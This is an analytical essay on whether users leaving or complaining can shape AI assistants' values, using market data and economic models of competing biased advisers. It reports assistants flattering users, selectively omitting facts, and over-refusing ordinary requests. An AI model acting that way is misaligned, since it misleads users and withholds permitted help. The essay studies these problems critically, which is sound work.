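# Can consumer choice discipline the values AI assistants are given?

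## What an assistant's values are and how leaving could change them

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chat or agent product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. More than a billion people now use one. The companies that make these assistants decide when they refuse requests, how readily they agree with users, how they handle politics, and what customers may use them for. People disagree about most of these decisions. One view is that users settle them by switching to the company whose decisions they prefer. Market discipline is when a company changes its conduct because customers leave or because it fears they will. People dispute whether it can shape an assistant's values.

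### What a company decides

Value choices are a company's decisions about which uses to permit and how its assistant behaves on matters where people disagree. Refusals are the most familiar kind. ChatGPT long declined most requests for erotica. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, but the company then postponed the change. Better engineering would not have settled the disagreement between users who found the refusal prudish and those who found the plan reckless.

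Candour is less visible. An assistant shown a weak business plan can point out the weakness or praise the plan. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant tends to agree with or flatter its user without good reason. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release because the new version praised almost anything people told it.

Under Anthropic's published guidance, Claude should set out the arguments on political questions such as abortion and, by default, not volunteer an opinion. Another company could have its assistant take a side or decline to discuss the subject, and each policy would suit some users.

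An assistant's permitted uses are set more by contract than in conversation. Anthropic's licensing terms exclude use in Greater China, and some banks have taken that to include Hong Kong. To comply with those terms, JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools available to its Hong Kong staff, as Nolan reported in *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (2026).

Companies shape an assistant's values mainly through training, in which staff, paid raters and other models score sample answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Some companies also publish documents describing the behaviour they intend, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The company also places standing instructions ahead of each conversation, which the user does not see on screen. Engineers can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, so they are a quick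 way to shift an assistant's tone or politics. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on another company's model, can add its own instructions. A model that discusses religion freely in its maker's app may discuss only algebra in a tutoring service.

Users may also object to the company but not to the assistant. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in February 2026 did not affect everyday conversations, such as one about a recipe, but it prompted calls for a boycott and, Nolan noted, a measurable spike in ChatGPT uninstalls. This distinction affects what leaving can do. People notice an assistant's behaviour when they use it and can sometimes change it themselves. For example, someone who dislikes flattery can write a standing request for blunt answers. People learn about a company's contracts or lobbying from the news and can't change them through a setting. Permitted uses don't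 fit neatly into either category, because they are rules about the product that most users will never encounter.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms here, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argued that these are the two ways managers learn that a firm or other organisation is getting worse. Exit means leaving a product one dislikes or using it less. Voice means complaining, protesting or campaigning, with or without leaving. Users of an assistant can exit by deleting their account or by taking their harder questions elsewhere, and they can exercise voice by pressing the thumbs-down button or organising a petition.

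Exit is easy for customers because they don't have to argue with anyone or even give a reason. But without a reason, a cancelled subscription looks the same whether the customer objected to an answer about immigration or to the price. Voice takes more effort and is easier to ignore, but it includes an explanation.

Hirschman preferred a mixture of alert customers, whose leaving gives a firm warning, and inert ones, whose continued purchases pay for repairs. If every customer left as soon as quality slipped, the firm would fail before it could fix anything, and if nobody left, its managers would have no reason to try. He also saw that leaving can be futile when competing firms share a fault. Each firm gains the customers whom the others have annoyed, so sales hold steady and no manager sees a problem.

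Albert Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The shippers best able to complain had switched to lorries. Exit (leaving) can therefore weaken voice (complaining), because the people who leave first are often the ones who care most about quality.

### What has to happen for leaving to work

Between an unpopular value choice and a company's change of mind lies a chain of conditions:

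1. Users notice the choice.
2. They mind it.
3. They have a better alternative, meaning an assistant that differs on this point and is not much worse at everything else.
4. They leave, or move enough of their use to matter.
5. Their leaving costs the company more than the choice earns it.
6. The company reads the reason correctly.

Each of these conditions is plausible, and a believer in market discipline can point to products where all of them hold. But the conditions combine by multiplication, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company with 100 million users makes its assistant more flattering because people chat for longer when it flatters them.

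| Step | Share who get this far (invented) | Users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | – | 100 million |
| Notice the flattery | 40% | 40 million |
| Mind it | 50% of those | 20 million |
| Have a better alternative | 50% of those | 10 million |
| Leave | 20% of those | 2 million |

In this invented example, twenty million people dislike the change and two million of them leave. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 8% of users pay $20 a month and each of the others brings in 25 cents of advertising, for a total of $183 million a month. If the users who leave are typical, the company loses about $3.7 million a month, or 2% of its revenue. If the extra chatting raises revenue from everyone who stays by 3%, it gains about $5.4 million. The company is then about $1.7 million a month better off and keeps the flattery, although eighteen million of its remaining users dislike it.

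The departures would also be hard to interpret. Suppose that five million users leave in an ordinary month for various reasons, and that the two million objectors leave over six months. That adds only about a third of a million departures a month to the usual five million. If one in twenty of the objectors fills in an exit form, and a third of those choose an option close to their real reason, the company will have heard from about 33,000 of the 20 million people who shared their view.

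The shares multiply, so halving any one of them halves the number of people who leave, and halving all four cuts it to a sixteenth, or 125,000. Doubling only the share who leave, from 20% to 40%, would cost the company about $7.3 million a month, more than it earns from the flattery.

Which users leave can matter as much as how many. If 24% of the two million who leave were paying customers instead of 8%, the loss would rise to about $10 million a month, and the flattery would no longer be profitable. A value choice that offends a few heavy spenders can be more dangerous to a company than one that mildly irritates everybody.

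The count of departures also understates market discipline, though it is hard to say by how much. Companies test changes on a sample of users first, and a bad result can lead them to drop a change before anyone leaves over it. People who choose a rival from the start aren't counted as leaving, but the company still goes without their money.

### The market in late 2026

OpenAI cites about 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, up from more than 900 million in late February, and Google said in August that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an assistant once a month is included in the monthly count but missing from most weekly counts. The best available number for Claude is an outside estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.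 It put Claude at 245 million monthly users in May, compared with 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

Market shares depend heavily on what one counts. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures unique users across app and web. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, relays estimates of web visits to seven assistants from the traffic analysts Similarweb. The firm Graphite counted both app and web sessions for six services, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the result.

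| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users, app and web, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday, from Sensor Tower |
| Web visits worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Web visits in the US, October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes, from Graphite |

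ChatGPT has either a little under half of the market or more than four-fifths of it, depending on the measure. This is probably because many people have tried Gemini or Claude, but ChatGPT users come back far more often, especially on their phones. The lower figure is encouraging for exit because it means many people already know an alternative, but judging by the higher one, that knowledge has not yet moved most of the use away from ChatGPT.

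All of these counts are incomplete. Web visits understate Gemini's use, much of which is through Android and Google's other products. They understate Microsoft's Copilot even more, since most people use it inside Windows or Office. Momentic also leaves out Meta AI, which has no site of its own, and the big Chinese-language assistants such as Doubao.

A fall in ChatGPT's share of web visits is not by itself evidence that anybody left, over values or anything else. Its share fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026. But according to Momentic, ChatGPT drew between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in every month from July 2025 to October 2026, while its rivals grew. Some people may still have left, because a flat total can conceal departures if others arrive.

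It is even harder to tell from figures like these why users come or go. Claude's web visits rose 24% in October 2026, the largest monthly gain of any assistant in the set. Anthropic had released three new models between 22 September and 7 October, but Momentic cautioned that the visits could not be attributed to any one of them from the data. OpenAI and Google know far more about their own users than Similarweb does, but they may still see the same drop in use whether people leave to try a rival's new model or leave in disgust.

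Most of these people pay nothing. In early December OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that this is roughly one weekly user in twelve. The total includes business plans, but the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February did not, so the apparent doubling somewhat overstates the growth. Search Engine Land reported over 9 million paying business users at the time of the February announcement, so a fairer starting point would be about 59 million.

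The proportion is lower among American consumers. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Moore (2026) used card-spending data to estimate that 4.5% had a paid personal plan for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August. In June, Bisaha (2026) reported in *A handful of American households pay for AI* that 3% of households pay for AI for personal use. Claude is an outlier, with 13% of its users paying, the highest rate that Sensor Tower found.

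OpenAI has meanwhile made the free product better and the paid one cheaper. Free users have had unlimited text chats since August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026). Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that the company expected an $8 plan with advertising to bring it to 122 million consumer subscribers this year. OpenAI loses less subscription revenue when someone cancels an $8 plan than when someone cancels a $20 one, though it also loses some advertising revenue.

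With advertising, free users also bring in revenue. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its advertising trial had reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million within six weeks. Spread over 900 million weekly users, that is about 11 cents per user per year, so at that stage the company lost almost no revenue when a free user left in anger. That amount will grow if advertising does, but Moore finds that essentially all AI revenue still comes from subscriptions and usage charges.

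The top tenth of spenders in Moore's data account for about half of all consumer spending on AI, and they disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work. If they left over a company's choice of values for its assistant, the company would see it in its accounts within a month or two. But they chose their tools to get work done, and may tolerate a lot they dislike in an assistant that does it well.

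## The case that competition gives users the assistants they want

People who trust competition to settle value choices start from the fact that someone who dislikes how one assistant handles a question can put it to another within a minute, often for free. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) writes that an angry user is "mere clicks away from an alternative product" and contrasts this with social media. Anyone who quits a social network leaves behind the friends and followers who stay on it, and this network effect can keep people on platforms whose rules they hate. Assistants don't keep users this way, because their answers to one person are no worse if all her friends use something else.

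Inserra, who works on free expression at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote a few months after Google's Gemini had refused almost every request for a picture of white people, even where history called for one. He thinks Google had every right to build such a product and its users every right to leave. He expects the market to do the rest. The more biased or restrictive the existing assistants become, the more room there is for one with other values, until people can have an assistant that fits their own. He fears regulation most, because rules that make entry expensive, or that prescribe what an assistant may say, cut off the supply of alternatives. (Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people within weeks, after public ridicule, so in that case complaint probably did at least as much as leaving.)

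David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, argued that having several strong AI companies makes it harder for one dominant company to ally with the state, the outcome he most feared because it could turn content rules into censorship. Axios reported his post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it with approval on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks counted five major American companies with models of similar ability, and he saw the models specialising, in personality among other things. He also expected open-source models to play a large role, since in his estimate they gave 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost and would suit customers who want control. He allowed that the market might still shrink to a few companies.

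### Why rivals might serve different groups

Companies that only want more customers can end up offering a variety of assistants, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of users want a cautious assistant and 30% want a blunt one. The products are otherwise equally good, and users divide evenly among the companies that suit them equally well. If two companies both offer caution, each has half the market, and neither will switch because a company that turned blunt would fall to 30%. If five companies all offer caution, each has 20%, and the first to turn blunt rises to 30%. The other four then share the remaining 70%, or 17.5% each. None of them gains by following, since two blunt companies would get only 15% each. Both groups of users now have the assistant they want, without having to agree on how blunt an assistant should be.

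In this example, a company gains by switching to serve a group only if the group is larger than the company's current market share. Five equal companies, each with 20% of the market, would therefore leave a group of 10% unserved. Real shares are far from equal, and a company with 3% of the market would gain by switching to that group. A newcomer has no customers to lose and needs only enough to cover its costs, which is why cheap open models and low barriers to entry matter so much to this view.

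*A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each laboratory build many kinds of AI on many documents of intended values instead of one, because diversity would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, produce value that no single design would, and avoid locking in one set of values. This would give users variety without having to change companies. But the company would still choose which sets of values to offer, and rivals can offer the ones it leaves out.

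### A market of biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that, under precisely stated conditions, competition can help a user even if no company shares the user's aims. They presented the paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, without knowing all the circumstances. Her utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to each combination of action and circumstances. Several providers, meaning companies with an assistant, know things that she doesn't. Each provider has its own utility function over the same combinations. It therefore cares what she ends up doing, perhaps for bad reasons, such as a financial stake in one of the drugs. In the version closest to an ordinary market, events run as follows:

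1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will reply at any point in any conversation. In practice this means releasing a model with a given set of safety filters and refusals.
2. The user studies the rules and picks the assistant that will serve her best on average.
3. She talks to it and acts. Everyone then receives their score for that action, including the providers she passed over.

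In Collina and colleagues' model, providers earn no subscription revenue, so a provider that loses the user loses its influence over what she does. Most people who talk about market discipline have lost revenue in mind instead. The paper asks how well the user does in a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules from which no provider can gain by changing its own rule alone.

The answer depends on whether the providers' biases point in different directions. The exact condition uses the idea of a convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of some given points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and that of three points is usually a triangle. A utility function is a list of scores, so it too is a point, in a space with one dimension for each score. The user's utility has to lie in or near the convex hull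 of the providers' utilities, give or take a constant. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ and a constant c such that, for every action a and every set of circumstances y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, u is the user's, and ε is the largest error that remains.

In one of the paper's examples, three drug companies each sponsor a medical assistant. Each company wants patients to recover, but also values a sale of its own drug at, say, an extra 0.3. Whichever of the three drugs the doctor prescribes, exactly one company gets its 0.3, so the average extra is always 0.1. Subtracting that constant from the companies' average utility leaves the doctor's own utility, even though no single company's aims match hers.

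### A prosecutor and a defence lawyer

Another of their examples has two providers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. A judge has to convict or acquit each of 300 defendants. She knows that 200 are guilty, but only the lawyers know which ones. The judge scores 2 for each right verdict and 1 for each wrong one. The prosecutor scores only from convictions, 2 for a guilty defendant and 1 for an innocent one. The defence lawyer scores only from acquittals, 2 for an innocent defendant and 1 for a guilty one. Whatever the verdict, the two lawyers' scores add up to the judge's. Their average is therefore half her score and gives the same ranking of verdicts, so the condition holds with no error.

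Either lawyer would mislead the judge if he were her only adviser. The prosecutor would call everybody guilty, so she would learn nothing from him and, since most defendants are guilty, would convict them all. The defence lawyer would call the 100 innocent defendants innocent, along with 100 of the guilty. She would acquit all 200, because anyone he calls innocent is as likely to be innocent as guilty, and she acquits when the chances are even.

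| What the judge goes by | Judge's score | Prosecutor's score | Defence lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor's blanket accusation | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| The defence lawyer's half-truth | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| The whole truth | 600 | 400 | 200 |

Suppose the lawyers now compete to be the one the judge listens to. If she is listening to the prosecutor and convicting everyone, the defence lawyer scores 0. He can offer her the whole truth, which is worth more to her, and when she switches to him his score rises to 200. If she is listening to the defence lawyer's half-truth, the prosecutor can make the same offer and raise his score from 200 to 400. The same happens under any arrangement that leaves the judge with less than 600. The lawyers' scores then also add up to less than 600, so at least one of them would score more by offering the whole truth, and the judge would accept because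 she gains too.

The general proof replaces the lawyers' total with a weighted sum of the providers' utilities. When the condition holds only to within ε, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. The bound is 2ε because the error applies both to the outcome she gets and to the outcome a provider could have offered her. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

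This works only if the lawyers react to each other. Collina and colleagues also calculate what happens when each lawyer plans as if he were the judge's only adviser, but she hears both. The accusation adds no information to the half-truth, and she scores 500, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer. So consulting several biased assistants does little in itself to protect a user if the assistants' makers ignore one another.

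### Which assumptions matter

The user also loses at most 2ε when she consults every provider, as long as a perfectly aligned assistant could have led her to the best action. A third theorem covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually takes the action that looks best. She may lose somewhat more, though little if her conversations are long and her choices fairly reliable. This theorem also assumes that her information and the providers' overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful.

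In the version where the user picks a single assistant, she knows how each one will behave and switches to another if it is even slightly better. Every provider can offer the conversation she would like best. The providers anticipate this and reach an equilibrium, although equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games of this kind. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and want later work to require less of the participants.

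I expect no more of real users than that later work does, but the convex hull condition worries me more, because it can fail even when users are perfectly informed.

The case for competition fails when all the providers share the same bias. Suppose each provider shares the user's aims except that it gains an extra 0.3 whenever she keeps chatting. Every weighted average of their utilities then contains the same 0.3. Shifting the average by a constant can reduce the largest error, ε, to 0.15, which still allows a loss of 0.3. This loss can occur because every provider prefers that she keep chatting whenever logging off would benefit her by less than 0.3, so none has a reason to act differently from the others, and adding ten more providers with the same bias would not help.

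Independent errors do less harm than a shared bias. If providers all aim at the user's utility and miss it independently, their errors tend to cancel out, but only slowly as providers are added. With ten actions and ten possible circumstances, 415 providers are enough under the paper's formula to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. The formula assumes a plain average, and well-chosen weights could do better with far fewer providers. Even so, a market with five or six serious companies can't rely on errors cancelling out. It needs companies whose interests conflict, as those of the drug companies do.

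Inserra cites a review that complicates his argument. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, found that the makers of the largest assistants had chosen sanitised models from the start. If every assistant is too cautious for a user, any average of them will be too. Inserra replies that such rules are unlikely to last when a newcomer can break them. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica only partly supports this, because the company postponed it.

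### How well mixtures of models match people

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match a person better than any one model does. In the first experiment, a language model told to judge by common sense stood in for the user and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The same model, under 100 rewordings of those instructions, stood in for the providers. The researchers fitted the mixture's weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With all 100 versions available, the best weighted mixture had about 52% lower mean squared error than the best single version. In a second experiment, the target was people's average film ratings, and the error fell by 71–75%. A plain average did worse on the films than the best single version, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

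A hundred rewordings of one prompt don't represent a hundred companies well. A third, more realistic test used OpinionQA, a dataset that compares Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine language models. For samples of 50 respondents on each of four sets of topics, weighted mixtures of the models again came closer to individual people than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as the researchers added models.

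None of this shows that competition would push companies towards the mixture. To test this, the researchers simulated small markets of up to six providers, who took turns changing their rules whenever doing so benefited them. The user never did worse than the theorem allows, and she usually did better. In most cases adding a second provider brought a significant gain, which is encouraging for a market with few companies. But the simulated providers were tables of scores that followed the model's assumptions, so the result is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about OpenAI or Google.

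### Many users with different aims

The judge in the model is one person, but value choices are contested because users disagree. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the model to many users with different utilities. They found that the outcome depends heavily on whether a provider can treat its users differently. A personalised assistant, such as a chat app with memory, can follow a separate conversation rule for each user. An anonymous assistant follows one rule for everybody, as does a model that anyone can download and run.

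Two farmers can stand in for the users in their proof. Only one of twenty crops will grow this year, and two assistants, A and B, both know which. A farmer scores 1 for planting that crop, 0.1 for planting nothing, and 0 for planting any other crop. A random guess scores 0.05 on average, so a farmer without advice plants nothing. A's maker gains 1 if the first farmer plants the right crop and 2 if the second farmer plants nothing. B's maker has the opposite interests.

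If the assistants are anonymous, A's maker can't inform one farmer without informing the other. It scores 2 if A stays silent and 1 if A tells the truth, so it chooses silence. B's maker does the same, and each farmer scores 0.1. If the assistants are personalised, A can inform the first farmer alone, which raises its maker's score from 2 to 3. B's maker has the same reason to inform the second farmer. Both farmers then plant the right crop and score 1, and each company scores 1 instead of the 2 it got when both kept silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which rivals that can charge each customer a different price drive prices down to cost.

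For personalised assistants, the general result requires a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Each provider's interests must divide into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts that concern her. If this condition holds, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the providers know.

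Anonymous assistants need a stricter condition, Strong Market Alignment. Each provider's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities, so it may care more about some users than others but must want little besides their good. One rule, such as disclosing everything, must also be best for everyone at once. If no such rule exists, a provider can use the first round of conversation to ask what kind of user it has and then adapt.

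New users can also make existing users worse off in an anonymous market. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything, and she scores 1. Then a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep idle, so it stops informing either of them, and the first user's score falls to two-thirds. With personalised assistants, she would have kept her original guarantee.

Companies can personalise some value choices but not others. A company can give one user blunt answers and another gentle ones, but it can't sign a military contract on behalf of only the users who approve. The model excludes such contracts anyway, since it covers only what an assistant tells its user. Personalisation also makes assistants harder to compare, but this difficulty doesn't arise in the model because each user can see every rule on offer to her.

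Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, this time with demographic groups as the users. Mixtures of models matched the groups' answers substantially better than the best single model, and adding models improved the fit. Among the ideological groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. Errors under the strong condition were about 30–40% larger. The guarantee for anonymous assistants also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider gives much weight to a group. With a single model, that factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000 for the worst-served group, and one or two more models cut it by orders of magnitude. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would permit a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorems depend on the largest error, but the experiments measured an average one, so the real guarantees would be even weaker.

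### What the world should look like if this is right

For competition to give users the assistants they want, assistants should differ from one another, with some on each side of what a given user wants. Researchers at Anthropic tested a set of models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios. In over 220,000 of them, at least two models behaved in meaningfully different ways, and in over 70,000 the gap was much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. But models differed by company on only some values, and violations of the models' written guidelines were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios with the most disagreement. Part of the variety is therefore probably accidental, and a company that never meant to offer it may remove it in the next release.

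Leaving an assistant must also be an effective way to influence its values. In particular, users must be willing to switch for a modest improvement in values, not only for better code or a lower price.

Companies can be expected to respond to one another's choices about values. If one wins users with a looser policy on refusals, its rivals should either loosen their own policies or specialise in serving the remaining users. Specialisation would be better evidence for the argument from variety, because users would again have only a single standard if every company copied the winner.

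Finally, the number of capable companies should not fall, or newcomers should keep arriving. In the invented market of cautious and blunt assistants, a 30% minority got what it wanted when there were five equal companies, but not when there were two. With two, no minority is large enough to tempt either company away from the majority.

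## The case that leaving cannot do the job

Even with many capable companies and easy switching, users could end up with assistants whose values most of them dislike. Four arguments support this claim. They rest on different assumptions, so rebutting one does not rebut the others.

### Companies set quality for the users who might leave

A marginal user is so nearly indifferent that a small change would make her leave or stay. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence argued that a monopoly chooses the wrong level of quality because it can't learn from prices how much quality is worth to the people who would buy anyway.

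A hypothetical free assistant has 100 users, each of whom brings in $1 a month in advertising. Ninety will stay whatever happens, out of habit or because their history is stored there. They would prefer candour, which would be worth $2 a month to each of them. The other ten prefer flattery, which is worth $5 a month to each of them, and would leave a candid assistant.

| Per month | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
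|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 | 100 |
| Company's revenue | $90 | $100 |
| Extra value of candour to the ninety | $180 | $0 |
| Value to the ten | $0 | $50 |
| Total | $270 | $150 |

The company flatters everybody and earns an extra $10, although candour would leave users and the company $120 better off in total. If the ten had wanted candour and the ninety flattery, the company would have made the assistant candid, and the ninety would still have had no influence.

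*A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) uses the example of a newspaper whose loyal readers dislike advertising but would pay a lot for the articles, while its marginal readers mind the advertising less. The newspaper therefore carries too much advertising. Weyl offers this as an illustration, not a finding, and cites work suggesting that readers may not dislike advertisements at all.

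A monopoly that sells to the buyers willing to pay the most has to set its price at what the last of them will pay. If it improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to that last buyer. Ellison's *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, shows that the monopoly therefore stops improving the product when that buyer's gain equals the added cost per unit. A planner who cared about everyone would use the average gain across all buyers instead. If all buyers are alike, the last buyer's gain equals the average, and the monopoly chooses the right quality.

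Quality can also come out right by accident. Suppose buyers' keenness θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a product of quality s is worth θs to a buyer, and each unit costs s²/2 to make. A monopoly then sells to the keenest third of people at a quality of 2/3, although its customers would on average want 5/6. A planner would serve two-thirds of people, and the best quality for that larger, less keen group is also 2/3. The monopoly sets quality too low for its average customer, but it also turns away less keen buyers, and the two errors cancel out. A free assistant turns few people away, so its errors are unlikely to cancel in this way. Tan and Wright (2018) make a related correction in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, a comment on Weyl's work. They point out that his formulas describe a platform's incentives when it adjusts its prices, not how far those prices end up from the ideal,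 and that the two can be very different.

A company with a personalised assistant could flatter the ten, be candid with the ninety and keep all $100, but personalisation wouldn't help with company-wide decisions such as contracts. It would also do little for people who never open the settings, because the company still has a reason to choose the default that suits users who might leave. Competition may help more. Spence's company is a monopoly, and good rivals give more people somewhere to go. As more users become marginal, the tastes of marginal users should move closer to the average.

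The companies have the data to settle this, since they can compare what users prefer with who cancels. If wavering and loyal users want the same thing on some value choice, the argument doesn't apply to that choice. The argument would be much stronger if companies kept releasing changes that most users rated worse but that reduced cancellations.

### Users can't reward honesty they can't detect

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. The term added to an older classification. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, illustrates the older categories with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which she has to drink. Repairs and medical treatment are harder to judge, because a good result doesn't prove that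 the work was needed. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) notes that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were sound. Similarly, a patient recovers from the removal of a healthy appendix. A bad result doesn't prove bad work either, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt soon after a competent check-up.

Users sometimes can't tell that an assistant has served them badly. A tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and the assistant gives her two arguments but omits a third that would have won. She loses the deposit and concludes that the law was against her. Someone whose business plan fails after the assistant praised it may blame the economy. Neither sees a reason to change assistants, and a company that spent money on better answers would gain nothing from either of them.

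Reputation is the usual remedy. Rasmusen summarises a 1981 model by the economists Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because a lapse would cost them future profits. A small extension shows how much this depends on detection. Suppose honest service costs a company k more per user per month than careless service, customers have a chance d each month of discovering carelessness and leaving for good, and the monthly interest rate is r. Honesty then pays only if the company's profit per user, after paying for honest service, is at least

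(r ÷ d) × k

Suppose honesty costs a company $2 per user each month and the monthly interest rate is 1%. If customers always find out about dishonesty, a monthly profit of 2 cents per user is enough to keep the company honest. If they have a 1% chance of finding out each month, the company needs a profit of $2. At 0.1% it needs $20, which is the full price of many subscriptions. If customers never find out, no profit is large enough. Price competition makes the problem worse because it reduces the profit a dishonest company would lose if caught.

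Markets sometimes deter fraud by experts, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the conditions under which they do, along with the institutions that deal with the problem. Assistants are easier to test than surgeons because anybody can ask them the same question again. A tenants' association could put a thousand deposit disputes to five assistants and have lawyers mark the answers. The chance of detection would then no longer depend on what one tenant can see. But this works only if testers think of the right questions and enough users act on the results.

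The argument would be weaker if an assistant lost users after an independent test exposed a fault those users hadn't noticed. It would be stronger if assistants kept improving on things users notice, such as speed and tone, but stayed the same on things only specialists can measure. The argument doesn't apply to refusals, because a user knows at once when an assistant has refused.

### Buyers may want confirmation

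The third argument is that competition gives people what they want, and they may want to hear that they are right. This would be true even if users saw what they were getting and companies responded to all of them.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, worked this out for newspapers. A newspaper receives some data, such as a new unemployment figure, and reports them with a slant. A reader with belief b gets

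utility = ū − χ(slant)² − φ(report − b)² − price

where ū is the basic value of reading the paper, χ measures her dislike of slant, and φ measures her taste for confirmation. She likes best a report that lies between her belief and the data, with a weight of φ/(χ + φ) on the belief.

Suppose the correct figure from the data is 0, every reader believes it is 10, and readers give equal weight to accuracy and to having their beliefs confirmed. A monopoly newspaper reports 5 and charges as much as its readers will pay. Two competing newspapers also report 5, but competition pushes their price down to zero, since the model ignores printing costs. A third newspaper would make no difference. If readers had no taste for confirmation, even the monopoly would report 0.

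Now suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −10 to 10. A monopoly that wants to keep them all reports 0. Two rivals report −7.5 and 7.5, although the readers at each extreme would be happiest with −5 and 5 respectively. The rivals move this far apart to avoid a price war, because the less alike they are, the less either gains by undercutting the other. Anyone who reads both can still recover the truth, because the newspapers slant by leaving facts out and each prints what the other omits. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy depends more on readers' differences than on competition.

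Sycophancy can also work by omission. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats it as a bias in which facts people see, unlike hallucination, which introduces falsehoods. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives the example of two true headlines, one about a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism and one about a child's severe reaction to a flu shot. A sycophantic assistant can show a worried user only the second. As the paper's title indicates, even a user who reasons perfectly from what she reads can form false beliefs.

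The problem is worse with assistants than with newspapers, because a newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, while an assistant can slant each answer towards the person who asked. Competition then makes each user's assistant cheaper but no more accurate, as it did with newspapers for the readers who all believed 10. Asking a second assistant helps little if it also slants its answers towards the user and leaves out the same facts. However, companies that offer free assistants have no prices to protect, so they have less reason to set their assistants' slants further apart than their users' views are.

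Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro take a more hopeful view of competition in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want the truth but don't know which sources are reliable, so they judge a source partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe. A simplified example shows why this is reasonable and why it tempts sources to slant their reports. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. She also thinks half of all sources are always right and the other half toss a coin.

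| | Her estimate that the source is a good one |
|---|---|
| Before it reports | 50% |
| It agrees with her | 62% |
| It contradicts her | 29% |
| It agrees with her, and she learns the claim was false | 0% |
| It contradicts her, and she learns the claim was false | 67% |

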